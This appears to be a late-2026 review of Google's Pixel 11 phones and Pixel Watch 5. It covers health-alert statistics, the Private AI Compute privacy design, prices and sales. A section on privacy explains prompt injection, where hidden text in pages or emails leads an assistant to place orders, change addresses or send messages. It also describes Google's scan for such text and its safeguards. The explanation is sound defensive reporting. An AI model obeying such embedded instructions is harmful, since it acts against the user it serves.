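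The table shows what one false call per person about every 22 years would mean for a million people who always wore the watch. It uses an assumed rate of 1,000 cardiac arrests outside hospital per million people a year, roughly the US figure.

| In one year | Number |
|---|---|
| False emergency calls | About 46,000 |
| Cardiac arrests with no witness | 500 to 750 |
| Unwitnessed arrests that the watch detects | About 340 to 500 |

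Only about one in 100 of these calls would be for a real unwitnessed arrest. The share could be even lower if watch owners are younger and healthier than average. Such a detector may still be worthwhile, because a person whose heart stops when nobody is around has very little chance of surviving without it. But much of the burden would fall on the emergency services, a concern that Sunshine also raised with Tom's Guide.

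The same calculation isn't possible for Breathing Emergency Detection without a published error rate, but the amount of test data gives a rough idea of what Google could know. If the company used 500,000 hours of data, or about 57 years of wear, and found no false alarms, a standard statistical rule would still allow a true rate as high as three in 57 years, or about 53,000 false alarms a year among a million wearers. Most would not lead to a call, since a conscious wearer can dismiss the alert, but the data would be far too limited to show that false calls are rarer than real emergencies.

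Laboratory tests also leave sensitivity uncertain. Van den Beuken, Tuinman and colleagues (2026), in *First automated detection of a cardiac arrest using a commercially available smartwatch*, note that developers have built cardiac arrest detectors largely on simulated or artificially induced events. Their report describes a single spontaneous arrest. Breathing Emergency Detection has a similar limitation, because a volunteer in a warm laboratory may have better blood flow at the wrist than someone who has collapsed after an overdose.

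### Regulatory status and availability

The two trend functions began reaching users on 24 September, when Weaver (2026) announced their release in *Our new health and safety tools are live in the Google Health app*. *Google rolling out blood pressure & insulin resistance, more on Pixel Watch 3, 4, 5* (Li, 2026) lists the compatible watches, and Engadget's *Google's newest Pixel Watch feature can monitor your blood pressure and insulin resistance* adds the Fitbit Air, Google's screenless tracker.

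| Function | Devices | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure trends | Pixel Watch 3, 4 and 5; Fitbit Air | Wellness function, not for medical use | Same wellness label; no CE mark mentioned at launch |
| Insulin resistance trends | Pixel Watch 3, 4 and 5; Fitbit Air | Wellness function, not for medical use | Same wellness label; no CE mark mentioned at launch |
| Breathing Emergency Detection | Pixel Watch 4 and 5 | Not available at launch; no clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | CE mark; available in several countries |

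The FDA generally doesn't review low-risk wellness products that make no claim to detect or treat a disease. This is probably why Google firmly rejects the word "prescreener" in its footnotes. Google doesn't list the countries where the trend functions are available in its launch posts, but it does note that in Japan and Mexico, blood pressure trends are called "Vascular Stress" and insulin resistance trends are called "Metabolic Stress".

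Breathing Emergency Detection launched in countries including Austria, Denmark, France, Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and the UK. Its CE mark indicates that it meets European requirements, but isn't a measure of how often it works. Google is talking to regulators about other markets, according to HLTH (2026), a health industry publication. Loss of Pulse Detection also launched first in Europe, in 2024, and the FDA approved it in February 2025.

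Tom's Guide's *I wore the Google Pixel Watch 5 for a week* called the watch the "new king of on-wrist safety" but a fairly minor upgrade over its predecessor. A week is too short to judge the blood pressure and insulin resistance trends, since the first summary requires a month of wear. *The Pixel Watch 5's blood pressure and insulin resistance trends* (Washenko, 2026) put the first reports in early October. Reviewers also can't safely stage a breathing emergency at home, so the safety praise is mostly for what Google says the watch can do.

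Engadget expects people to act on the trends despite the disclaimers, and hopes they will adopt healthier habits. A false alarm that leads someone to walk more does little harm. False reassurance is more dangerous, because a wearer whose trend looks steady might put off a blood pressure check that would have found a problem.

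## Privacy and protection against misdirected actions

The Pixel 11 and the Pixel Watch 5 work with messages, emails, screen contents, location and health data. Personal data could reach people who should not see it, and the assistant could do something its user did not want. These risks need different protections, because encryption can stop an outsider from reading a user's email, but an assistant that is allowed to read the email could still follow a malicious instruction in it.

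### Following a flight email through Google's protections

When a friend messages to ask what time the user lands, the phone has to process both that message and the airline's confirmation email to offer a flight card. In a May 2026 security post, Google named three protections for the data behind such suggestions: Private Compute Core and protected KVM, which work on the phone, and Private AI Compute, which works on Google's servers. The post lists them with "or" and doesn't match them to particular steps, so the description below covers what each would do with the email, but the email's actual route is unconfirmed.

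Private Compute Core is a part of Android isolated from other apps and from the internet. A model running there can match the friend's question to the arrival time without giving the messaging app access to the email. The app gets the flight details only if the user taps the card and shares them.

Protected KVM, or pKVM, guards against a more serious attack, in which someone takes over Android's kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel normally enforces the boundaries between apps, so an attacker who controls it can cross them. With pKVM, the phone can do sensitive work in a virtual machine, a small separate system with its own memory. A layer of software beneath Android stops even the kernel from accessing that memory. Malware that had taken over Android could not read the copy of the email in the virtual machine, although it might still find the original in the Gmail app.

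If the task needs a larger model, the phone can use Private AI Compute. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, a security audit, describe the route in detail, and Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), a technical brief, explains what happens to the data afterwards:

1. The phone proves to one server that it is a genuine device and receives an anonymous token, which works like an admission ticket. This server never sees the email.
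2. The phone connects through a relay run by Cloudflare or Fastly, two internet companies. The relay hides the phone's internet address from Google and can't read the encrypted request.
3. The phone sets up an encrypted channel to a Google server, which has to prove that it is running approved software. This proof is called attestation.
4. The server passes the request to other protected servers, and then to TPUs that run a Gemini model. Most of these servers use enclaves, isolated areas whose memory the machine's administrators can't read.
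5. Another server checks the answer against Google's policies, and the answer returns to the phone.
6. The system discards the email and the answer when the session ends.

The server that checks the device doesn't see the request, and the servers that process the request don't learn which device sent it. However, Anderson and colleagues point out that the contents of a request may still identify its sender. A flight confirmation, for example, contains the passenger's name. Hiding the internet address therefore achieves less for an email than for a general question.

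### What "not even Google" means

Yagnik (2025) promised in *Private AI Compute* that no one but the user can access data in the system, "not even Google". In their audit, Anderson and colleagues reached a narrower conclusion, that Google has robustly limited the risk of exposing this data "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so".

A model can't practically work on encrypted data, so an email has to be readable inside the TPU, which Google designs. Cryptographic methods can avoid this for simple tasks, but Anderson and colleagues estimate that running a modern AI model is millions to billions of times more demanding. Google also runs the central system that approves server software, so the company could approve a version that copies user data.

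Private AI Compute protects users well against a dishonest employee or a hacker who breaks into one server. It protects them much less if Google changes its policy or a government compels the company to hand over data, and users have to trust Google not to weaken the system.

The audit has its own limits. Google hired the security firm NCC Group to do it, according to the firm's *Public Report* (2025). Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the work, including 15 person-days on the public summary. They did not examine the phone apps that use the system, so the audit can't show whether Magic Cue sends more of a user's email than it needs. They also relied partly on Google's word that error logs never contain user data. Google said it removes such data automatically but couldn't rule out bugs.

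The most notable privacy finding was that someone might identify a user by comparing the timing of traffic at different points. The auditors rated this as hard to exploit, and Google replied that the large number of simultaneous users makes such matching difficult. The auditors also noted that the length of an encrypted message roughly reveals the length of the text inside it.

Google has since made the system easier to check. In September 2026, it published a tamper-proof public record of its server software and the results of another independent audit, according to *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026). Phones will be able to confirm that a server's software is authentic and unaltered before they send personal data. The public record makes secret changes harder, because outsiders can inspect it for software that doesn't belong.

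The same announcement, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026), also introduced a plan to store personal context on Google's servers, so that an assistant could continue a conversation on another device. Private AI Compute had previously kept nothing after a task, so an intruder could not steal past requests. Google says the keys to the stored data will exist only on the user's devices. If this works as described, a stolen database would be useless without a key, but the server would still have to decrypt the data briefly each time the model used it.

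### Which features use which protection

*Android Introduces New Privacy and Security Protections*, an article by the independent privacy group Privacy Guides, fairly complained that it was unclear which protection applies to which feature. It also said that Google's announcement of Private AI Compute mentioned only the Recorder app, but Yagnik named Magic Cue too. The table shows what Google and later press reports have confirmed.

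| Feature | Protection |
|---|---|
| Magic Cue and similar proactive features | Google names all three; Magic Cue began using Private AI Compute in November 2025 |
| Recorder summaries | Private AI Compute, to support more languages |
| Pixel Screenshots | Private AI Compute, reported in June 2026 |
| Gboard's personalised suggestions | Private AI Compute |
| App automation | Google's security post names none of the three |
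| Rambler and Intelligent Autofill | Google's security post names none of the three |

The entry for Pixel Screenshots, an app that searches a user's saved screenshots, comes from *Pixel Screenshots no longer exclusively uses on-device AI*. The app used to do all its AI processing on the phone, so phone owners' data began to leave the device after they bought it.

9to5Google reported in August that Gboard bases its suggestions on the user's typing history and, in supported messaging apps, a snapshot of the screen. This at least partly explains how the keyboard's writing tools can imitate a person's style. It also means that Gboard processes the other person's messages in a chat without their agreement.

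For features without a named protection, the security post says only that many Gemini Intelligence features use the same infrastructure as Google's other products. That infrastructure may be very secure against outsiders, but Google doesn't promise that its own staff can't see the data.

In February, Android Authority found a notice in a test version saying that trained reviewers look at screenshots from app automation tasks if the user has turned on Keep Activity, a setting that saves Gemini activity. A screenshot of a delivery app could show a home address and past orders. Sign-to-text, by contrast, never sends the user's video to Google.

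Pixel owners can check some of this themselves in the phone's log of requests to Private AI Compute. To see the log, according to 9to5Google, they have to turn on Android's developer options and then open a menu several levels down in the security settings.

### The Titan M3 and quantum computers

All four Pixel 11 phones have a Titan M3 security chip alongside the Tensor G6. Google says the Titan M3 meets the same certification standard as the chips in SIM and bank cards. It also supports what Google calls quantum-safe secure boot.

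When the phone starts, secure boot checks the digital signature on its system software and refuses to run software without a valid one. A powerful enough quantum computer could forge the types of signature most devices use today, making malicious software look genuine. The Titan M3 uses newer methods, standardised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that should resist such a computer.

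TNW attributes the timing to the risk that criminals will steal encrypted data now and decrypt it once quantum computers are good enough. That is a real concern for stored messages, but it doesn't justify quantum-safe secure boot, because a forged signature is useful only while the phone is in use. A better reason is that Boone and Rathi promise seven years of updates, which would keep the Pixel 11 in service until 2033. No quantum computer can break current encryption yet, so buyers get protection for later years rather than a benefit they can notice now. The chip doesn't affect whether Gemini follows a bad instruction.

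### How hidden instructions can mislead an assistant

Prompt injection uses text in a web page, email or app to make an AI act against its user's wishes. Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) includes a harmless example, a website with invisible instructions for any AI reading the page to change its tone. A user who asked for a summary might get an oddly worded one without knowing why.

This can work because a language model receives the user's request and the page's text in the same form and has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. A hidden instruction may cause an assistant that only writes summaries to give a strange answer, but Google warns that with an assistant that operates apps, it could lead to an unwanted order, a changed delivery address or a message sent in the user's name.

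Outside researchers have misled Gemini through content it reads, and Google has fixed the flaws they reported.

To find out how common such text is, Google searched a public archive that stores two to three billion web pages a month. Software looked for typical phrases, Gemini judged whether they were out of place, and people checked the results. Most of the suspicious text was fairly harmless. Some people were playing pranks, while others wanted AI summaries to favour their business or tried to keep AI agents away. A small number of pages contained text meant to steal data or delete files, mostly in crude ways. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google didn't publish the number of cases, so the increase could be a few pages or thousands.

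The study covers only part of what Gemini reads on a phone. The archive leaves out most social media and pages that require a login, and it contains no private emails or chats. The study is therefore more relevant to auto browse in Chrome than to Magic Cue, which reads the user's messages.

Ordinary mistakes in automated tasks, such as adding the wrong item to a cart, happen more or less by chance, but attackers can choose the text that Gemini sees. A defence that stops 99% of hidden instructions in a test may do much worse in practice, because attackers will look for the 1% that succeed and reuse them against many people.

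### Google's safeguards for automated tasks

Google's security post and its help page for app automation describe several protections. The table separates those Google had documented as working by June from those it only promised in May.

| Safeguard | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | The user chooses "Always allow", "Ask every time" or "Do not allow" | Available |
| Restricted apps | Gemini works only in supported apps that are relevant to the task | Available |
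| Switches for each app | The user decides which apps Gemini can operate | Promised for later in 2026 |
| Confirmation | Gemini aims to ask before it sends a message or changes an address | Available |
| Handover | Gemini may pause so that the user can sign in, enter a password or complete a purchase | Available |
| Permanent notice | A notification stays on the screen while Gemini works | Available |
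| Activity history | Android lists the assistants and apps involved in the last 24 hours | Promised "soon" |
| New defences in Android | Android adds protection against prompt injection | In development |

Neither the Pixel 11 launch post nor the help page announces the three promised safeguards, so it is unclear whether Google had released them by December. Users can check the settings for the app switches and Android's Privacy Dashboard for the activity history.

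Google's post says that Gemini can access only the apps "you allow it to work in", but the June help page describes one permission for all screen automation, with no separate switches for each app. A user who wants help with groceries but not with ride-hailing can choose "Ask every time" and refuse the ride-hailing tasks, but would also have to answer the prompt for every grocery order.

Asking the user to confirm a purchase is probably the most useful of these protections against prompt injection, because the user can reject an order they never asked for even when Gemini has failed to recognise the hidden instruction. But the strength of this protection depends on what triggers the request. If Gemini decides when to ask, a hidden instruction might influence that decision. A rule in Android that blocked every purchase until the user tapped to confirm it would be harder to get around. Google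 doesn't explain in its post or help page which design it uses.

The permanent notice shows that Gemini is active, but not whether it is doing the right thing, so the user still has to open the live view and watch. The planned activity history would help afterward, but it covers only 24 hours. Someone who noticed on Monday that an address had changed on Friday wouldn't find the change there. Google's description also doesn't include a record of individual actions, which the user would need to work out what went wrong.

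Proactive suggestions carry less risk because the user has to tap them, but they can still contain false information from other people. Google tells Magic Cue users to be careful with suggestions about new contact details, changed invoices and calendar invitations. For example, a fraudster could email a fake change of bank details, and a suggestion based on that email might look more trustworthy than the email itself because it appears to come from the phone.

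Privacy Guides called Google's description of its safeguards for Chrome "a bit vague" and said it did not make clear how users could protect themselves against prompt injection. For now, Google mainly advises users to supervise each task, even though this takes time, and to give Gemini only tasks they are comfortable with.

### The claim to the best AI privacy on a phone

Boone and Rathi cite Counterpoint Research for the claim that the Pixel's AI experience "has the most privacy protection on a phone". According to a footnote, Counterpoint's report was commissioned and compared the Pixel 11 Pro with Apple's iPhone 17 Pro, Samsung's Galaxy S26 Ultra, the Oppo Find X9 Ultra and the Motorola Razr Ultra 2026.

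Counterpoint Research's *Agentic AI Makes Privacy & Security Scorecard 2026* (2026) judged the phones on three criteria: data isolation and security, transparency, and control. The firm chose these criteria after surveying 12,225 smartphone users in six countries, who wanted more personal AI but insisted on safeguards. According to the public summary, the Pixel 11 series "performs well across the scorecard", but the summary doesn't include scores or the weight of each criterion.

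The weights given to security, transparency and control could decide which phone ranks first. Suppose phone A scores 9 for security and 6 for each of the other two, while phone B scores 7 for security and 9 for each of the others. With equal weights, phone B wins by 8.3 to 7. If security counts for 70% and the other two for 15% each, phone A wins by 8.1 to 7.6. These scores are invented, but Counterpoint Research describes Apple as strong on security and weaker at showing users what its AI is doing. A buyer who cares mainly about security might therefore rank the phones differently.

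Two of the three criteria also concern what users can see and change, which favors the Pixel because it has live views, notifications and many settings. But an assistant that can't read the screen or place orders needs fewer controls. Counterpoint notes that the Motorola and Oppo phones did not yet have the most advanced automation but should get much of it with an update to Android 17. That update could change the comparison.

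The summary doesn't mention any attempt to attack the phones or mislead their assistants. According to Google's footnote, the evaluation covered the phones as they come out of the box, and some features may not be available in every country. The summary credits Samsung with a single switch that keeps all Galaxy AI processing on the phone, and doesn't mention one for the Pixel. Samsung's switch doesn't cover Gemini on the same device.

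Counterpoint's findings could be true despite Google's payment, and its criticisms of the other phones are specific enough for buyers to check. A footnote in Google (2025) also credits both companies with an earlier comparison of security features on five phones. The evidence supports a narrower claim than Google's, that the Pixel 11 gives its owner unusually detailed control over AI features. It doesn't show that personal data is safer on a Pixel than on an iPhone.

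Independent evidence on phone assistants remains thin, partly because developers publish little about their agents' safety. Only four of the AI agents in an index described in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* had their own system card, a document that sets out an AI system's abilities, risks and test results. One of the four was Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, but app automation launched on the newer Gemini 3. To compare the Pixel's protection with its rivals', outsiders would need similar documents for the assistants on all five phones, with results showing how often each one followed a hidden instruction in testing.

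## Prices, availability and reviews

Google raised the starting price of every new phone by $100 and the watch's by $50. Two of the phones now start with 256 gigabytes of storage instead of 128, so $100 overstates their price increase for the same storage. The table compares the US prices in Google's *You can officially buy the Pixel 11 phones and Pixel Watch 5* (2026) with the Pixel 10 prices in MacRumors' *iPhone 17's Competition* (2025). The watch's earlier price and the storage comparison come from Engadget's *Google's Pixel 11 Pro and Pro XL have less RAM*.

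| Device | Previous model | 2026 model | Change at equal storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 11 | $799 | $899 | Roughly none |
| Pixel 11 Pro | $999 | $1,099 | Roughly none |
| Pixel 11 Pro XL | $1,199 | $1,299 | $100 more |
| Pixel 11 Pro Fold | $1,799 | $1,899 | $100 more |
| Pixel Watch 5, 41 mm | $349 | $399 | Starting price up $50 |

The larger watch costs $429. The Pixel Tag costs $30, or $100 for four, according to ABC News.

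The 256-gigabyte Pixel 11 Pro costs about as much as last year's 256-gigabyte model but has 12 gigabytes of memory instead of 16. Buyers who would have been satisfied with 128 gigabytes of storage can no longer get a new Pixel flagship for $800.

The pattern is similar in Australia, where the Pro XL costs A$100 more than its predecessor at every storage size, according to Finder's *Google Pixel 11 series*.

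### How much of the rise memory explains

Google announced in July that prices would go up, and blamed the cost of memory. In 9to5Google's *Google confirms Pixel 11 price increase* (2026), Google vice president Shakil Barkat cited Morgan Stanley data showing that the price of a gigabyte had risen from $2.80 in 2025 to $12. Barkat called this a sixfold increase, but $12 is about 4.3 times $2.80.

These figures give a rough estimate for the Pro XL, whose storage did not change:

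- 16 gigabytes in the Pixel 10 Pro XL: 16 × $2.80 = $44.80
- 12 gigabytes in the Pixel 11 Pro XL: 12 × $12 = $144

The difference is $99.20, almost exactly the price increase. Keeping 16 gigabytes would have cost Google another $48 per phone. The close match is partly coincidence, because Google may not pay the market price and other parts, such as storage, have also become more expensive. Still, memory could plausibly account for the whole increase.

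The higher cost of memory explains less of the watch's price increase. At an extra $9.20 per gigabyte, the watch would need more than 5 gigabytes of memory to account for a $50 increase, far more than smartwatches usually have.

Samsung's prices support Google's explanation. The Galaxy S26 and S26 Plus also went up by $100, to $899 and $1,099, with 256 gigabytes of storage and no cut in memory, according to PhoneArena's *Pixel 11 Pro might get less powerful so it doesn't get pricier*. But Engadget points out that AI companies, including Google, helped cause the shortage by buying memory for their data centres.

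At launch, Google offered up to $600 for a trade-in towards the Pixel 11 Pro and up to $700 towards the Pro XL. By the start of December, Amazon had cut the Pixel 11 by $200, the Pro by about $270, the Pro XL by $350 and the Fold by $250, according to PhoneArena's *Google Pixel 11 release date, price, specs, and must-know features*. All four then cost less than their predecessors had at launch, although the older phones also get discounts.

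### Two years with a Google AI Pro subscription

The three Pro phones come with six free months of Google AI Pro, which normally costs $19.99 a month. Boone and Rathi say its benefits include higher usage limits for Gemini, 5 terabytes of cloud storage and Google Health Premium. The offer is for US residents aged 18 and over, and Google charges automatically after the free period unless the user cancels.

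The table shows the cost of keeping the subscription for two years, before tax and at launch prices. It assumes that Google doesn't change the monthly fee.

| Phone | Phone price | Months paid | Subscription | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 11 | $899 | 24 | $479.76 | $1,378.76 |
| Pixel 11 Pro | $1,099 | 18 | $359.82 | $1,458.82 |
| Pixel 11 Pro XL | $1,299 | 18 | $359.82 | $1,658.82 |
| Pixel 11 Pro Fold | $1,899 | 18 | $359.82 | $2,258.82 |

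The subscription adds about a third to the price of a Pixel 11 Pro. It also reduces the price difference between the Pixel 11 and the Pro from $200 to $80, but only for buyers who would have paid for AI Pro anyway.

Most people probably don't need a paid subscription for app automation. The free limit in March was about five requests a day, and few households order that many rides and meals. Google Health Coach and auto browse in Chrome are better reasons to subscribe, since neither is available on the free plan.

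### Who can use the features

Google restricts Gemini Intelligence to users aged 18 and over in selected countries and languages, and says heavier use of some features may require a subscription. In June, app automation also required a personal account rather than a work, school or supervised one, and it worked only in English. Google also limited how many tasks Gemini could handle at once.

Whether a Pixel 11 can carry out tasks in apps depends on the buyer's country. At launch, it could do so only in the United States, according to Android Central's *The Pixel 11 series is here, but Google saved the big upgrades*. Keverenge reported that by 10 November the feature was available in India, Japan, South Korea, the UK and the US, although not on the Pixel 10 in South Korea. Pixel 11 buyers in Canada and Germany still did not have the feature, which Google had promoted since February.

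### Which features reached other phones

Much of what was new in August was soon available elsewhere. The table shows how widely the main features were available by the start of December.

| Feature | Availability outside the Pixel 11 series |
|---|---|
| App automation | Pixel 10, Galaxy S26 and Samsung's 2026 foldables |
| Rambler | Pixel 10 series, from November |
| Personalised suggestions | Pixel 10 series, from November |
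| Create My Widget | Pixel 10 series, from November |
| Sign-to-text | Select Pixel, Samsung and Motorola phones, from December |
| Device Help | Any Pixel with Android 17 |
| Magic Capture and dubbing of media | Apparently none |
| Instant Night Sight and 120x zoom | Apparently none; Pixel 11 Pro and Pro XL only |

Device Help lets the user describe a problem, such as a screen that is too bright at night, and Gemini brings up the relevant settings. Android Authority learned at the end of August that Device Help was not exclusive to the Pixel 11.

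The November update also lets Gemini on both Pixel generations add grocery items mentioned in a conversation to a shopping list in Google Keep, a notes app.

The entries marked "apparently none" are inferred from the November and December updates, which Keverenge and Schenck describe without mentioning those features. Some exclusives depend on hardware, which Google cannot add to older phones with an update. HiLight, for example, is a set of coloured lights around the flash of the Pro and Pro XL that glows when Gemini is listening or a favourite contact calls. Fajardo (2026) announced in *Pixel 10 with Gemini Intelligence, custom widgets, and more* that HiLight would also signal new messages.

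At the start of December, Schenck named the Pixel 11, the Pixel 10 series, the Galaxy S26 series, Samsung's 2026 foldables and the Motorola Signature 27 among the phones with Gemini Intelligence. Google requires such phones to have 12 gigabytes of memory, an approved chip and an on-device model, to pass a set of tests on Android 17 or later, and to meet quality targets once they are on sale. It plans to enforce these targets further in 2027. An earlier version of Google's requirements gave crash rates as an example of these targets.

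The 12-gigabyte memory requirement will probably keep Gemini Intelligence off cheap phones for some time. At $12 a gigabyte, that much memory costs a manufacturer $144, which is hard to fit into the budget of a $300 phone. Barkat told 9to5Google that Google was working to reduce the memory that Android and its apps need, which could eventually allow a lower requirement.

### Europe

No European Union country was on the November list for app automation. Europeans also get less from Google's paid AI plans. Constantin (2026), in *Google adds three features to its AI plans*, reported in September that Google blocks Gemini Spark, which carries out tasks on the web, in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and gave no reason.

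EU regulation may have affected availability. *EU forces Google to open Android under Digital Markets Act* (Stan, 2026) reported that on 16 July, four weeks before the launch, the EU ordered Google to open Android to rival AI assistants and share search data with competitors. The order was made under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that sets rules for the largest technology companies. Google has until July 2027 to give other companies' agents broader access, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Google and Apple are clashing with the EU* (2026).

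But the Act can't fully explain the gaps, because it doesn't apply in the UK, where Google offers app automation but not Spark. Google may have separate legal concerns in each market, or may be releasing the features in stages.

The order could matter more for app automation than for any other feature. If the order opens Computer Control, the system behind app automation, to more assistants, phone owners in Europe could one day choose another company's assistant to fill a grocery cart.

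### What reviewers made of the phones

Reviewers broadly agreed that the software had changed more than the hardware, especially on the cheapest model. On launch day, Android Central called the Pixel 11 a "tame upgrade" with much the same design, cameras and battery as the Pixel 10, and saw more progress in the Pro phones. Tom's Guide was harsher, calling the Pixel 11 "a swing-and-a-miss" in the title of its review.

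Of the new software features, reviewers most liked Rambler and Magic Capture, which each do one job when the user asks. They were less enthusiastic about the more ambitious Proactive Assistance and app automation.

The camera hardware did change in some respects. Boone and Rathi list a larger main sensor in the Pixel 11, with 56% more light sensitivity, and a redesigned telephoto camera in the Pro. Android Central's launch-day article, written before it tested the phones, described the standard model's cameras and the Pro's telephoto camera as unchanged. Its later camera review and PetaPixel's both found the Pro's telephoto pictures better than last year's.

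Other critics thought the hardware had become worse. A PhoneArena columnist objected to Google cutting the Pro's memory while raising its price, at a time when AI models on the phone need more memory and the most expensive Samsung and Apple phones had gained it. Google responded in a statement to Engadget that this year's Pro would run faster and more smoothly than last year's 256-gigabyte version. The benchmark results support the claim about speed, but they don't measure how well the phone keeps many apps open at once, which less memory would make harder.

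The watch had a similar reception, with Tom's Guide also seeing only a minor upgrade.

The November update weakened the case for Pixel 10 owners to buy a Pixel 11, because it gave them Rambler, probably the most popular of the new AI features, for free. The main remaining reasons to upgrade are the camera, the faster chip and live dubbing.

### Apple and Samsung

Samsung was both a competitor and a partner, since its foldables had Gemini Intelligence before the Pixel 11 did. The Galaxy S26 and Pixel 11 both cost $899, have the same storage and offer app automation. The Pixel adds Magic Capture and dubbing. Samsung's more expensive S26 Ultra was much faster than the Pixel in benchmarks.

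Apple had fallen behind in AI, according to ABC News. In June, Apple announced new AI features built with Google's Gemini model, with an emphasis on privacy. Google supplies AI technology to both of its main rivals in the US, which makes it harder for the Pixel to stand out through Gemini alone.

### Sales after the launch

The Pixel 11 raised Google's share of US smartphone shipments, but not to last year's level. The share rose from 3% in the second quarter of 2026 to 6% in the third, compared with 7% a year earlier, according to Counterpoint Research figures reported by Oberoi (2026) in *Google gains US smartphone market ground as Samsung and Motorola slip*.

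| Company | US share, Q3 2025 | US share, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 50% | 57% |
| Samsung | 24% | 25% |
| Motorola | 12% | 8% |
| Google | 7% | 6% |

Google's share of the US market fell from 7% to 6%, according to Counterpoint, while the whole market shrank by 9%. Google therefore shipped roughly 22% fewer phones than a year before, though Counterpoint rounds the shares, so the true fall could be anywhere from about 9% to 33%. Shipments fell even though the Pixel 11 went on sale on 20 August, eight days earlier in the year than the Pixel 10.

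These figures cover all Pixel phones, so they don't show how many people bought a Pixel 11 or whether the AI features influenced them. Higher prices may have put some buyers off, but Apple gained share in the same shrinking market.

Counterpoint estimated that worldwide Pixel shipments rose by 16% in the second quarter, before the launch, mainly because of the Pixel 10 and the cheaper Pixel 10a (Kitson, 2026, *Google Pixel keeps growing in a declining market*). In the third quarter, Android's share of global smartphone sales fell from 79% to 74%, its lowest for that time of year, while the whole market shrank by 16%, according to Counterpoint data in *Android just had one of its worst quarters, and Apple is benefiting* (Sharma, 2026).
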